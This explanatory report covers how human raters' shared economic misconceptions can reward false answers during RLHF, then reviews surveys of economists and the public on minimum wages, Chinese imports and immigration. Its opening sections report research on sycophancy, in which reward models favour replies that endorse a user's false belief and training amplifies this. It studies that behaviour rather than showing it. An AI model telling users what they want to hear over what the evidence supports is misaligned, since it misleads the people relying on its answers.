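# Economic Errors That Human Feedback Can Reward: Where Economists and the Public Disagree

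## How raters' beliefs about economics reach a model's answers

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers first train them to predict text and later adjust them with feedback, much of which has come from people who compare a model's answers and choose the one they think is better. A person paid to do this is a *rater*. Raters have beliefs about prices, trade and jobs, and surveys have shown for decades that the public's beliefs on these subjects often differ from those of economists. When raters share a popular mistake, their choices can push a model toward it. A *rewarded economic error* is a false economic claim that raters on average prefer to the correct one.

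For example, a user asks a chatbot whether a rent cap would make housing cheaper for everyone in a city, and the model produces two answers. In the popular answer, the cap makes housing cheaper for everyone because landlords can no longer charge as much. In the economists' answer, the cap helps tenants who already have a lease, but landlords offer fewer homes over time, so people still searching may pay more or find nothing. Both answers are polite, fluent and about equally long. A rater with no training in economics picks the popular one.

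### From one choice to a trained model

That pick is a *preference comparison*, a rater's judgment that answer A is better than answer B to the same question. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a three-stage procedure that uses these comparisons. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then tune the language model to produce answers that the second model predicts people will prefer. The starting point is a *base model*, a language model that has not yet been trained on feedback. In its public notice on model training, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, likens a model at this point to a sophisticated autocomplete.

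The second model, the *reward model*, takes a question and an answer and returns a score. Developers fit it to the raters' comparisons so that a wider gap between two answers' scores predicts that raters will prefer the higher-scoring one more often. In the rent case, the reward model receives the question, the two answers and the rater's choice, but not the rater's reasons, so a choice made because of a warmer tone looks the same in the data as one made because of a belief about landlords. A single comparison has little effect, but if most raters choose the popular answer to most questions about rent caps, that answer's score rises, and the scores of similar answers about other price limits probably rise too.

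Individual raters can have considerable influence. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early demonstration of the method, usually collected only one label per comparison so that it could cover as many comparisons as possible. Raters agreed with the researchers about 73% of the time. On comparisons with several labels, taking the majority vote of three raters raised agreement from 72% to 77%. Voting helps when raters make independent mistakes, but it doesn't correct a belief that most of them share. If 60% of raters prefer the popular answer on rent caps, a majority of three independently chosen raters will pick it about 65% of the time, so voting makes the error slightly more common.

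In the last stage, developers adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more frequent, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses when this adjustment makes a model worse. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for the whole procedure, and sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse a user's view even when it is false. Light training makes the model worse when answers that endorse a false belief score higher on average than answers that correct it. A short formula can express this condition in terms of raters' choices.

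They also tested this idea on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. They then kept only the highest-scoring of several replies. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen reply endorsed the user's mistake more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest. The questions came from general-knowledge sets, so the share for economics could be higher or lower, but the mechanism does not depend on the subject.

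A developer who checks the result with the same pool of raters will not notice the problem, because a model that has learned the popular answer will look improved to raters who believe it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warned that such a check shows that the model has fitted its raters' judgments, but not whether those judgments capture what matters.

### Why a rater may prefer the popular answer in good faith

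The rater in the rent case was asked for the better answer and chose the one that seemed true, which was neither lazy nor dishonest. Shapira and colleagues call this tendency to prefer the answer that matches one's own belief *self-agreement*.

Asking raters to judge accuracy does not remove the effect of their beliefs. Anthropic's notice lists accuracy among its human reviewers' criteria, along with quality, helpfulness and safety. But a rater who believes that rent caps lower all rents will mark the economists' answer down on accuracy as well. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), a study of why raters disagree, cites earlier work in which people's judgments of an answer's correctness almost perfectly matched their judgments of its overall quality, and adds that errors can be hard to detect while rating.

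Self-agreement differs from sycophancy, although researchers often discuss them together. The user in the rent case asked a neutral question, so there was no stated view to agree with. The two effects occur together when the user and the rater hold the same misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when one person both writes the question and judges the answers. They offer self-agreement as a possible cause but did not measure it. Most of the evidence concerns agreement with the user, so it bears on the rent case only indirectly.

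The closest experiment is in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for comment. For each prompt, five crowd workers, who were not the users and could not search the internet, chose between a persuasive reply that agreed with the user and a reply that corrected the user and explained why. Workers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise as false. The experiment did not measure workers' beliefs, so those who chose the agreeing reply may have shared the misconception or been unable to tell which reply was right.

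Raters' beliefs may well have only a small effect on a model's answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, graded replies in three large collections of human comparisons by how far they agreed with the user. In Anthropic's crowd-worker data, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points; the rest were ties. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on replies to their own questions, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which sampled raters from five countries. The gap was often widest where the user was right, and rewarding agreement does no harm in those cases.

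These figures are strong evidence against the idea that raters like flattery in general, but weaker evidence against the idea that they favor answers that match their own beliefs. Raters with no taste for flattery could still believe that rent caps make housing cheaper for everyone, and an average over tens of thousands of conversations on every subject would not reveal it. The Meta study does rule out the assumption that raters' choices push toward error everywhere, so the search for errors has to go claim by claim.

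Some raters have no opinion on rent caps. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on sixty years of survey research in which people answered questions they had never considered, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever came to mind. Purely random choices would cancel out over many comparisons, but in the two datasets the researchers examined, the inconsistency leaned in a particular direction. When they removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Those ratings concerned harm, not economics, but if something similar happens with rent caps, an answer that gives a simple story about landlords may have an advantage even among raters who hold no view.

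### Which claims can be errors

Raters can disagree with economists without being mistaken. A *positive claim* is about what is or would be true, and evidence can test it. A *normative claim* is about what ought to be done, and it rests partly on values. "A rent cap would make housing cheaper for everyone in the city" is positive, and "the city ought to cap rents" is normative. Only the positive claim can be an error. Someone can accept everything economists believe about the supply of housing and still favour a cap because they think protecting long-standing tenants matters more than giving newcomers choice.

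In practice, raters' choices mix their factual beliefs with their policy preferences. A rater who favours rent caps may reject the economists' answer because it reads like an argument against the policy, and the recorded choice will be the same as if the rater had disputed the facts. When an answer combines a forecast with a recommendation, its label is therefore poor evidence of what the rater thought of either.

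In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed three policy statements with a chatbot, including one that a four-day workweek should become the standard. They found the version instructed to put accuracy before agreement less respectful and less satisfying than the other versions. On a separate test of factual questions, where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, that version reached 81.9% accuracy, against 59.6% for the same model without special instructions. The low ratings show that a chatbot loses approval when it disagrees, but not that participants preferred falsehoods, since nobody can be factually wrong about whether a shorter week *should* be standard.

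The Meta study's grading scheme similarly separates claims grounded in values or faith from claims that evidence refutes. It has another label for claims with substantive evidence or expert disagreement on both sides. Economics needs that label too, because when economists disagree about a positive claim, a rater who takes one side has not made an identifiable error, and a developer has no agreed answer to train toward.

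### Why economics is a useful test

Predicting where raters' beliefs will distort feedback requires knowing both the right answer and how many people believe the wrong one. For most subjects, only one of these is known. Sharma and colleagues knew that their 266 misconceptions were false but had no poll of how many people held each one, so they ranked them by difficulty using the probability a language model gave to each being true. For moral questions, there are plenty of polls but no answer key.

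In the 1996 Survey of Americans and Economists on the Economy, the public and professional economists answered the same questions. Other researchers have since asked ordinary Americans questions from the University of Chicago's regular poll of leading economists, now the Clark panel. Few other fields have comparable surveys on so many questions. The economics surveys make it possible to predict, before any training, which economic claims a group of ordinary raters would probably get wrong. The predictions are imperfect because raters are not a random sample of the public and because economists' agreement is strong evidence but not proof.

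### What kinds of feedback developers use in 2026

Paid raters without special credentials are no longer the only source of feedback, and how much they still influence a model's answers about economics depends on the mix of sources. Developers' documents describe four kinds of feedback.

**Lay raters.** Anthropic's notice describes human reviewers who evaluate several responses to the same prompt, but it doesn't give their qualifications. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning, and the company's longer report on the model has a section on crowd workers. Such workers have sometimes received little guidance. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) quotes Anthropic's description of an earlier data collection, in which the company chose "to largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions" about what counts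 as helpful.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes work with "experienced professionals" to create data that represents real-world knowledge work. Writing examples is a different task from comparing answers, and people don't learn the effects of a rent cap by working in law or accounting.

**Written rules.** According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the reasoning its models learn through reinforcement learning lets them follow specific guidelines and policies that the company has set. Anthropic trains Claude on written principles, partly through Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers against those principles. A *rubric*, a list of criteria for grading an answer, serves the same purpose for a single question or task.

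Some training uses an AI model in place of human raters. Sharma and colleagues report that for Claude 2, in 2023, people judged helpfulness and AI judged harmlessness. An answer about rent caps would most naturally have been judged for helpfulness, and so by people. AI grading has since spread, but it is not automatically neutral. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against AI judges whose rubrics stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy. Its rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher than with rubrics that played those values down. They chose these values because they were likely to produce this effect, so the result shows that it can happen, not how often it does.

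Neither Anthropic's notice nor OpenAI's summary gives the proportions of these kinds of feedback, so nobody outside the companies can tell from them how much lay raters influence a current model's answer on rent caps. Researchers therefore have to start with the economic claims, finding what economists agree on and measuring how far the public differs from them on the same questions. From that difference they can calculate how strongly raters' choices would push a model toward the popular answer. Tests on trained models then show whether this affected the models' answers. Where it did, developers can correct the labels by rewriting the instructions to raters or changing who does the rating.

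## Which economic claims economists agree on

A rater's belief about rent caps or tariffs is a mistake only if economists have a better-supported answer. One economist's opinion doesn't establish that, because there are economists on either side of almost any policy. A developer needs to know how many economists accept a claim, how many reject it and how many are unsure. Two sources provide these counts. A small panel of prominent economists votes on new statements about twice a month. In a series of larger surveys, members of the American Economic Association (AEA), the profession's main body in the United States, have answered many of the same questions about once a decade since 1990.

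### How the Clark panel works

The Clark Center for Global Markets at the University of Chicago runs the *Clark panel*, formerly the IGM Economic Experts Panel. According to Gordon and Dahl's *Views among Economists* (2013), the organisers built it in 2011 by giving equal representation to the top seven American departments (Berkeley, Chicago, Harvard, MIT, Princeton, Stanford and Yale) and picking economists of different ages and political persuasions. The Economics Observatory's *How do the views of experts and the public differ* reports that the panel at one point had 41 members, 35 of them men. By the time the Clark Center polled it on artificial intelligence and unemployment, the panel had 45 members, 42 of them at the same seven universities. The Center also runs a European panel.

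For each poll, the organisers draft a statement about a current question and usually send it in advance to panelists, who can object to vague wording. Each panelist then votes strongly agree, agree, uncertain, disagree or strongly disagree. A panelist can also choose "no opinion" or not reply. Those who vote rate their confidence from 1 to 10 and may add a short comment. The Center publishes every vote under the panelist's name.

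Small changes in wording can change the result. In 2015 the Center asked whether a $15 federal minimum wage would make employment among low-wage workers "substantially lower". The economist Richard Schmalensee commented, "Lower, probably; substantially lower, not clear at all." Panelists who shared his view of the evidence could reasonably have chosen different answers. Since September 2022, according to the Clark Center's *Methodology*, statements have described the size of an effect with only two words. "Substantial" means large enough to matter for the behavior in question, and "measurable" means that the effect has a clear direction, though experts might dispute whether it is substantial. Some statements still combine two claims, so a panelist who disagrees may be rejecting only one of them. For example, a 2026 statement on the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* page is that removing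 the cap on earnings subject to payroll tax would substantially improve Social Security's finances and also make the program more progressive.

The Center publishes two graphs of each result. The unweighted graph shows shares of the whole panel, including members who did not reply. The weighted graph leaves out those members and weights each vote by the panelist's confidence, so a vote with confidence 8 counts twice as much as one with confidence 4.

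These measures can differ widely, as they do in the Clark Center's *AI, Innovation and Society* poll. The Center asked its 50 European panelists whether an effective national ban on ChatGPT and similar chatbots would measurably harm innovation. Thirty-one agreed, one disagreed, seven were uncertain, one had no opinion and ten did not reply. Agreement was 62% among the whole panel, 97% among the 32 people who took a side, and 87% after weighting by confidence.

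The share of all panelists who agree with a claim falls whenever busy people skip a poll. Gordon and Dahl found no significant correlation between failure to reply and the characteristics of the question, so skipping a poll probably reflects a lack of time more than doubts about the claim. The share among those with an opinion avoids this problem but leaves out the people who were unsure, so it has to appear beside the uncertain share. Weighting votes by confidence favors panelists from some doctoral programs. After allowing for age, expertise and other characteristics, Gordon and Dahl found that panelists with doctorates from Chicago rated their confidence about 1.5 points higher than those with doctorates from Berkeley. Experts on a subject were about 0.7 points more confident than other panelists. Because the weights depend more on where someone studied than on whether they know the field,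 the unweighted votes are the better basis for deciding what counts as an error.

### How far economists agree

Gordon and Dahl analysed the panel's answers to its first 80 statements. They counted a response as a rejection of the consensus when a panelist disagreed with a statement that most of the others agreed with, or the reverse. Only 6% of responses were rejections, and 32 of the 80 statements had none. Statements with a large academic literature drew about 25 percentage points fewer uncertain answers and 8 points fewer rejections than statements with no literature. The most divisive statement was about whether cheap gas from fracking would significantly boost American exports of goods, a question with little research behind it and no obvious partisan split.

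However, Gordon and Dahl define consensus generously. In one early poll, economists responded to the statement that the Federal Reserve's new policies in 2011 would raise growth by at least one percentage point in 2012. Fifty-four percent disagreed and 41% were uncertain, and Gordon and Dahl classed this as consensus because nobody agreed. Training a model to reject the claim flatly would be odd when so many of the experts were uncertain.

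The AEA surveys reach far more economists but offer cruder answer choices. In *Consensus among economists 2020*, Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez (2021) put 46 propositions to members who had agreed to take part in survey research. They contacted roughly 8,100 people and kept about 1,400 responses. Respondents could agree, agree with a proviso or disagree, but had no "uncertain" option, so anyone unsure could only skip the question or choose the nearest answer.

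The researchers used three tests of consensus. First, at least 67% of respondents had to be on the same side, counting agreement with a proviso as agreement. Second, the answers had to be concentrated enough, as measured by entropy, which is highest when answers are spread evenly. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares choosing each answer, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, and dividing by its maximum gives an index between 0 and 1. They set the upper limit at 0.80, so a 70–15–15 split passes with 0.75 and a 65–20–15 split fails with 0.81. Third, the answers had to differ statistically from an even three-way split. They called the consensus on a proposition "strong" if it passed all three tests, "substantial" if it passed two and "moderate" if it passed one.

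With 1,400 responses, almost any departure from an even split is statistically detectable, so the label "moderate consensus" can apply even when economists are divided. In 2020, it applied to the proposition that a minimum wage increases unemployment among young and unskilled workers, although 30% agreed, 35% agreed with a proviso and 35% disagreed. Economists can also reach strong consensus on a value judgment, which no majority can settle. For example, 86% agreed, at least with a proviso, that the distribution of income in the United States should be more equal.

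Economists agreed more in 2020 than in earlier decades. Of the 37 propositions in both the 2011 and 2020 surveys, 13.5% reached strong consensus in 2011 and 29.7% in 2020.

### A working rule for settled claims

A *settled claim* is a positive claim on which nearly all economists with an opinion agree and few are uncertain. A *contested claim* is a positive claim on which they are divided or largely uncertain. As a working rule for polls, a claim is settled if at least 80% of the panelists with an opinion are on one side and fewer than 25% of the panel are uncertain, and contested otherwise. The claim about banning chatbots is settled, with 97% on one side and 14% uncertain. The claim about the Federal Reserve is contested because 41% were uncertain, even though everyone with an opinion agreed.

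Both cut-offs are choices. Eighty percent means four economists on one side for every one on the other. The 25% limit is a little above the panel's usual level of doubt. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) covers 885 propositions up to January 2026, and 21% of possible responses to them were "uncertain". Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez chose 67% instead of 80%, and their online appendix, *Alternative consensus measures*, describes their thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary (but consistent)".

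A 2026 survey shows how the choice of cut-off and denominator can change which claims count as agreed. The Employment Policies Institute, which campaigns against minimum wage rises, told Fox News that it had surveyed more than 160 American economists. The Washington Stand reported that 74% expected young, entry-level workers to lose jobs under a $15 minimum wage, and 89% expected this under a $20 minimum. With a cut-off of 80%, the $20 claim passes and the $15 claim fails. At 70% both pass, and at 90% neither does. The $15 claim could also reach the 80% cut-off if economists with no opinion were excluded. If 13 of the 160 had no opinion, the 74% would become about 80% of those who had one. The survey can't settle whether economists agree on these claims, because its sponsor had a stake in the answer.

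A strict rule for calling a claim settled is safer when correcting feedback. A developer who wrongly treats a contested claim as settled will mark raters with a defensible view as mistaken and teach the model to state one side of the dispute as fact. A strict rule may leave some popular errors uncorrected, but that makes the model no worse than before.

### Whether minimum wage rises cost jobs

In the simplest model of a labor market, employers buy less labor when it costs more, so a minimum wage above the market rate reduces employment. But if employers have the power to set wages, a firm that would have to raise everyone's pay to attract one more worker may keep both wages and staffing low. A legal minimum can then raise pay without reducing employment, up to a point.

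Economists once leaned heavily toward the view that minimum wages reduce employment. *The 30-Year Debate Over the Minimum Wage Is Still Not Settled* (Jayakumar, 2026) quotes the *Wall Street Journal* as saying that a 1994 paper by David Card and Alan Krueger "blew up the consensus". The paper compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had just raised its minimum wage, with restaurants across the border in Pennsylvania, which had not, and found no loss of jobs in New Jersey. The AEA surveys, which kept the same wording for three decades, show how economists' views changed afterwards.

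| Year | Agree | Agree with proviso | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 62.8% | 19.6% | 17.6% |
| 2000 | 45.6% | 27.9% | 26.5% |
| 2011 | 40.0% | 34.5% | 25.5% |
| 2020 | 29.8% | 35.1% | 35.0% |

*Share of AEA respondents who agreed that a minimum wage increases unemployment among young and unskilled workers.*

Research on the minimum wage still points both ways. David Neumark and Peter Shirley collected studies of American minimum wages from the early 1990s to 2021. According to UC Irvine's *Reopening the minimum wage debate* (2026), most of them show that an increase lowers employment, especially among younger and less-educated workers. Business for Fair Minimum Wage's *Business and Minimum Wage Research Summary* (2026), a campaign document that favors increases, quotes an article in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* which found that low-earning and young people earned significantly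 more and had stable employment after increases. City Journal's *Minimum Wage Defenders Proven Wrong?* (2026) reports that Arindrajit Dube and his coauthors found little or no effect on jobs in two recent studies that used newer statistical methods, and describes a challenge to that work. Much of the argument is over which places make a fair comparison for a state that raises its minimum, because such states may already have been growing faster or slower than others. The estimated effect can change with the comparison group.

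The size of the increase also matters. When the Clark Center asked about a $15 minimum wage in 2015, Larry Samuelson of Yale said that existing estimates describe the effects of small changes and give little insight into such a large one. Daron Acemoglu of MIT thought that low minimum wages have no significant effect on employment but that the effect probably grows at higher levels. European panelists made similar comments when the Clark Center asked them about $15, and several called the evidence mixed.

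The American panel has voted on the question at least three times. The 2013 figures come from the Clark Center, the 2015 figures from the Washington Examiner's *Economists split on how $15 minimum wage hits jobs*, and the 2021 figures from FEE, a free-market foundation.

| Year | Claim | Agree | Disagree | Uncertain | Agree, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $9 would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find work | 34% | 32% | 24% | 52% |
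| 2015 | $15 by 2020 would make low-wage employment substantially lower | 26% | 24% | over 26% | 52% |
| 2021 | $15 would lower employment for low-wage workers in many states | 45% | 14% | 33% | 76% |

All three claims are contested under the working rule. The 2021 claim comes closest to passing, and would pass with cut-offs of 75% and 35%. The rows do not form a trend, because both the wage level and the wording changed. To agree with the 2021 claim, a panelist needed to expect only some loss of jobs in many states, not a substantial loss.

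In 2013 the panelists also voted on whether a $9 minimum wage's benefits to low-skilled workers outweighed its costs enough to make it desirable. Forty-seven percent agreed and 11% disagreed, although the same panelists had split almost evenly on whether it would reduce employment. Several who expected some job losses thought the higher earnings were worth it.

### Whether Chinese imports did lasting local harm

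Few claims in economics have broader support than the general case for trade. Economists agree that trade raises average income and that some people lose by it. In each AEA survey from 1990 to 2020, 94 or 95% of respondents agreed, at least with a proviso, that tariffs and import quotas usually reduce general economic welfare. In 2012, nearly everyone on the Clark panel who took a side agreed both that trade with China makes most Americans better off and that it makes some workers in competing industries worse off.

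It is harder to say how much they lose, and for how long. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson started the modern debate in 2013 with *The China Syndrome*. They divided the United States into local labor markets and measured how far each had specialized in goods that China began to export in large quantities, such as furniture or clothing. To separate China's rise from changes in American demand, they used the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries. Between 1990 and 2007, the more exposed places lost more manufacturing jobs, had higher unemployment and saw more people leave the labor force. *The China Syndrome* attributed about a quarter of the national fall in manufacturing employment to Chinese competition. In 2021 the three economists reported that employment rates in the hardest-hit places were still depressed in 2019, almost a decade after the surge in imports had leveled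 off.

Comparing places can show that a furniture town did worse than a town without furniture factories, but it misses the gains both towns share, such as cheaper goods and cheaper parts for American manufacturers. Lorenzo Caliendo, Maximiliano Dvorkin and Fernando Parro used a model of the whole economy to include these gains. In 2019 they estimated a loss of about 550,000 manufacturing jobs, or 16% of the decline between 2000 and 2007, alongside a gain for the country as a whole. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that many of the large firms that cut factory jobs were adding service jobs at the same time, often in other parts of the country.

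More recent work suggests that part of the disagreement is about whether to measure recovery by the number of jobs in a place or by how the workers who lost their jobs fared. In *Places versus People* (2025), Autor, Dorn, Hanson and two coauthors followed individual workers as well as towns. After 2010 the number of jobs in exposed places more than recovered, but young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs there accounted for nearly all of the growth. The former manufacturing workers mostly stayed where they were and did not make up their lost earnings. The share of local people in work also remained lower.

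The AEA surveys had no proposition on local losses. The closest was that growing income inequality in the United States is due primarily to the benefits and pressures of a global economy. Seventy-five percent of respondents disagreed in 2000, 59% in 2011 and 64% in 2020. That proposition is too different to apply the working rule, so we class the size and persistence of local harm as contested based on the research.

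Anyone checking a model's answers about trade with China has to separate settled claims from disputed ones. The claim that this trade made the average American poorer contradicts what economists agree on. Economists still dispute how large the damage to manufacturing towns was and whether it was permanent, so an answer that describes it as small or as permanent should include the evidence against that view. Raters who have watched a local factory close may dislike an answer that dwells on average gains, and they have good reason to if it leaves out local losses.

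### Whether immigration lowers low-skilled workers' wages

In the 2020 AEA survey, 97% of respondents agreed, at least with a proviso, that immigration generally has a net positive effect on the American economy. NAE (2017), an open letter from economists to the president and congressional leaders, described the agreement on immigration's broad economic benefit as "near universal". This agreement is about the country as a whole, which can gain from immigration even if a particular group of workers earns less because of it.

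In theory, immigration may or may not lower the pay of workers without a high-school diploma. New arrivals may push pay down if they compete for the same jobs. But they also spend money, employers build more capacity when labor is plentiful, and workers who speak better English may move into jobs that involve more communication. The net effect depends on how easily employers can substitute immigrants for these workers, and that is hard to measure because immigrants tend to go where jobs are already growing.

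Economists have argued for decades about how the Mariel boatlift affected wages in Miami. In 1980, about 125,000 Cubans left the port of Mariel for Florida within a few months, for reasons unrelated to Miami's economy, and increased the city's labor force by about 7%. David Card compared Miami with similar cities and found almost no effect on the wages of less-skilled workers. In 2017, George Borjas reexamined the data for only non-Hispanic men who had not finished high school and found that their wages fell by at least 10% and perhaps by as much as 30%. Critics replied that his sample was very small. Michael Clemens and Jennifer Hunt pointed out that its makeup changed just after 1980, when the government survey began to include more low-earning Black men, which would lower the sample's average wage even if nobody's pay had changed.

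In 2016 a panel of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the research and concluded that immigration has little effect on overall wages over periods of ten years or more. Where studies find wage losses, earlier immigrants are the most likely to be affected, followed by native-born workers without a high-school diploma.

The AEA proposition that easing immigration restrictions will depress the average wage drew 49% disagreement in 2011 and 64% in 2020, while outright agreement fell from 16% to 12%. Disagreement is still short of 80%, and the proposition concerns the average wage, not pay at the bottom. The Clark Center asked its panel whether many low-skilled American workers would be "substantially worse off" if more low-skilled foreign workers came each year, unless others compensated them, and whether the average citizen would be better off. More panelists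 agreed than disagreed with each statement, but a large minority was uncertain. The answer "immigration lowers wages" is therefore too vague to mark right or wrong unless it specifies whose wages and over what period.

### Objections to using a panel as the answer key

Critics object that the panel is small and that its members come from a handful of elite American universities, which would matter if economists elsewhere gave different answers. The AEA surveys are one check, since their respondents include business and government economists as well as academics, and these respondents agree with the panel on trade in general. But respondents choose whether to take part, and among those who gave their politics in 2020, about 47% called themselves liberal or very liberal and 11% conservative or very conservative. The European panel is a partial check on American assumptions, though many of its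 members also teach at elite universities, some of them in the United States.

Van Gunten, Martin and Teplitskiy (2016), in *Consensus, Polarization, and Alignment in the Economics Profession*, add that the organisers ask many easy questions, such as whether the gold standard would be an improvement. On 30% of the items they examined, no panelist took the side opposite the most common answer. Asking easy questions inflates any estimate of how often economists agree in general, but it matters much less when judging a single claim, since that depends only on the votes on that claim.

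Ideology is a more serious worry, and researchers who analyzed the panel's votes have reached different conclusions about it. Gordon and Dahl took statements on which one answer fitted a free-market view and the other reflected concern about fairness or market failure, and tested whether some panelists consistently gave one kind of answer. The pattern was no different from what chance would produce. Van Gunten and colleagues had a longer record, covering 51 panelists and nearly 200 statements. They used principal component analysis, which finds the single scale that accounts for as much of the variation in answers as possible. The scale they found ran from support for government intervention to support for free markets, and it accounted for 10 to 12% of the variation. When they shuffled the answers at random 1,000 times, no shuffle produced a scale that strong. Panelists at Chicago, Stanford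 and Yale were on average closer to the free-market end than those at Harvard, MIT, Princeton and Berkeley. Panelists with Republican ties were also closer to that end on average.

Van Gunten and colleagues make the stronger case, because Gordon and Dahl's tests were designed to find separate blocs and could easily miss a gradual tilt. The tilt mattered most on subjects such as the 2009 fiscal stimulus, bank bailouts, school vouchers and the minimum wage. The working rule's 80% threshold already gives some protection against it. If the seven departments have equal numbers of economists and only those at the four more interventionist departments accept a claim, agreement is only 57%. To reach 80%, about half of the economists at the other three must accept it too.

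This safeguard fails if nearly all economists share the same bias. Mohsen Javdani and Ha-Joon Chang tested for a bias of this kind in *Who Said or What Said?* (2019). They showed statements by prominent economists to 2,425 economists in 19 countries, randomly attributing each statement to a mainstream source, a critic of the mainstream, or no one. Agreement fell when the mainstream name was removed or replaced, even though 82% of participants had said that people should judge a statement only by its content. Panelists vote on statements without an author's name, so this effect cannot change their votes. But the experiment is evidence that economists do not judge arguments neutrally, and that deference to respected names may have helped shape the views they bring to the panel.

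Heterodox economists, who work outside the discipline's mainstream, also argue that if leading departments hire people who share their methods, agreement in polls of those departments may reflect hiring more than evidence. The panel has no heterodox members, and Van Gunten and colleagues acknowledge that including them might have widened the range of opinion. But the mainstream is less uniform than these critics suggest. In 2020, 54% of AEA respondents disagreed that the standard competitive model is generally more useful for understanding the American economy than models of imperfect competition. Justin Wolfers, quoted in economist Bryan Caplan's newsletter, Bet On It, argues that there is "remarkable agreement" on most policy questions and that the press obscures it by always finding a dissenter.

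The heterodox objection is strongest where the answer depends on which model an economist trusts, and weakest where researchers have repeatedly measured the effect. A developer can account for it by reading the studies behind a panel vote before treating the result as an answer key. Economists' views also change. In 2011, 63% of AEA respondents agreed, at least with a proviso, that a large trade deficit harms the economy. By 2020, 65% disagreed. A list of settled claims should therefore date each entry and be rechecked every few years.

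## Surveys that ask economists and the public the same questions

The simplest way to find out how many ordinary people reject a claim that economists consider settled is to ask both groups the same question. The *belief gap* on a statement is the difference, in percentage points, between the share of economists and the share of the public who agree with it. Researchers have made such comparisons since 1996 and have found wide gaps on some questions each time. They disagree about what a gap means, because people who answer differently from economists may be mistaken or may have understood the question differently.

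### The 1996 survey

The Survey of Americans and Economists on the Economy (*SAEE*) covered 250 economists and a random national sample of 1,510 members of the public in 1996. The economists were a random sample of AEA members who had a doctorate, worked full time as economists and specialised in domestic economic policy, so the survey reached well beyond the elite departments on the Clark panel.

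Both groups answered 37 questions. In 18 of them, respondents said whether something, such as high taxes or too many people on welfare, was a major reason, a minor reason or not a reason why the economy was not doing better. Other questions were about whether something was good or bad for the economy, how wages and family incomes had changed over 20 years, and whether the next generation would live better.

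The first report on the survey, Robert Blendon and colleagues' *Bridging the Gap between the Public's and Economists' Views of the Economy* (1997), found that the public had a bleaker view than economists of how the average family had fared and was more pessimistic about the years ahead. Bryan Caplan of George Mason University later calculated that economists took 15 of the 18 suggested reasons for the economy's problems significantly less seriously than the public did, and only one, the slow growth of business productivity, more seriously. The groups agreed that the gap between rich and poor had grown, and their average answers on how much an effective president can do for the economy were identical.

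Caplan sorted the public's disagreements with economists into four groups. *Anti-market bias* is underestimating the benefits of the market mechanism, and *anti-foreign bias* is underestimating the benefits of dealing with foreigners. *Make-work bias* is underestimating the benefits of saving labor. *Pessimistic bias* is overestimating economic problems and underestimating the economy's past, present and future performance. Calling these disagreements biases presumes that the public is wrong, an assumption Caplan's critics dispute.

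### Whether income or politics explains the gap

Economists earn more than most people and have safer jobs, and critics often accuse them of bias toward free markets. If their answers only reflect their circumstances or their politics, those answers are a poor standard for judging the public's. Caplan tested both explanations on the SAEE data in two papers published in 2002.

In *Sociotropes, Systematic Bias, and Political Failure*, he fitted an ordered logit, a regression for answers that come in ranked steps. The model places each person on a continuous scale of, for example, worry about immigration, and cut-points on the scale turn that position into "not a reason", "minor reason" or "major reason". For each step j,

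log [ P(answer above j) / P(answer at or below j) ] = β·x + γE − c_j

The variable x lists the person's race, age, sex, income, job security, recent and expected income growth, party, ideology and education. E is 1 for an economist and 0 for anyone else, and c_j is the cut-point. If economists' income or party explained the gap, γ would shrink toward zero once x included them. On the question about immigrants, γ was −1.78, so an economist's odds of giving a more severe rating were e^−1.78, or about 0.17, times those of an otherwise similar non-economist.

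The estimate of γ was statistically significant at the 5% level on 31 of the 37 questions. Income was significant on only four, and chance alone would produce about two. To rank the variables, Caplan combined each one's p-values into a single statistic, λ = −2 Σ ln pᵢ, which grows as the p-values shrink. λ was about 1,816 for being an economist, 720 for education, 486 for ideology and 124 for income. This method treats the questions as independent, although the same people answered all of them, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the values of λ.

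The companion paper, Caplan's *Systematically Biased Beliefs About Economics* (2002), added controls for the possible explanations one at a time. It rejected the idea that the gap reflects only economists' self-interest. Controlling for education narrowed the gap, but it stayed large. Adding controls for ideology and party loyalty, if anything, widened it slightly.

The way these errors vary with politics explains that last result. *Economic Bias and Ideology*, an analysis of the General Social Survey, found that Americans who call themselves Republicans or conservatives show less anti-market and make-work bias than Democrats and liberals, even after controlling for demographics. Conservatives, though not necessarily Republicans, show more anti-foreign bias, and pessimistic bias has no strong link to party or ideology. Economists are on average to the left of the public, so matching them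 with equally left-leaning members of the public compares them with people whose views on markets and jobs are further from theirs than the average person's.

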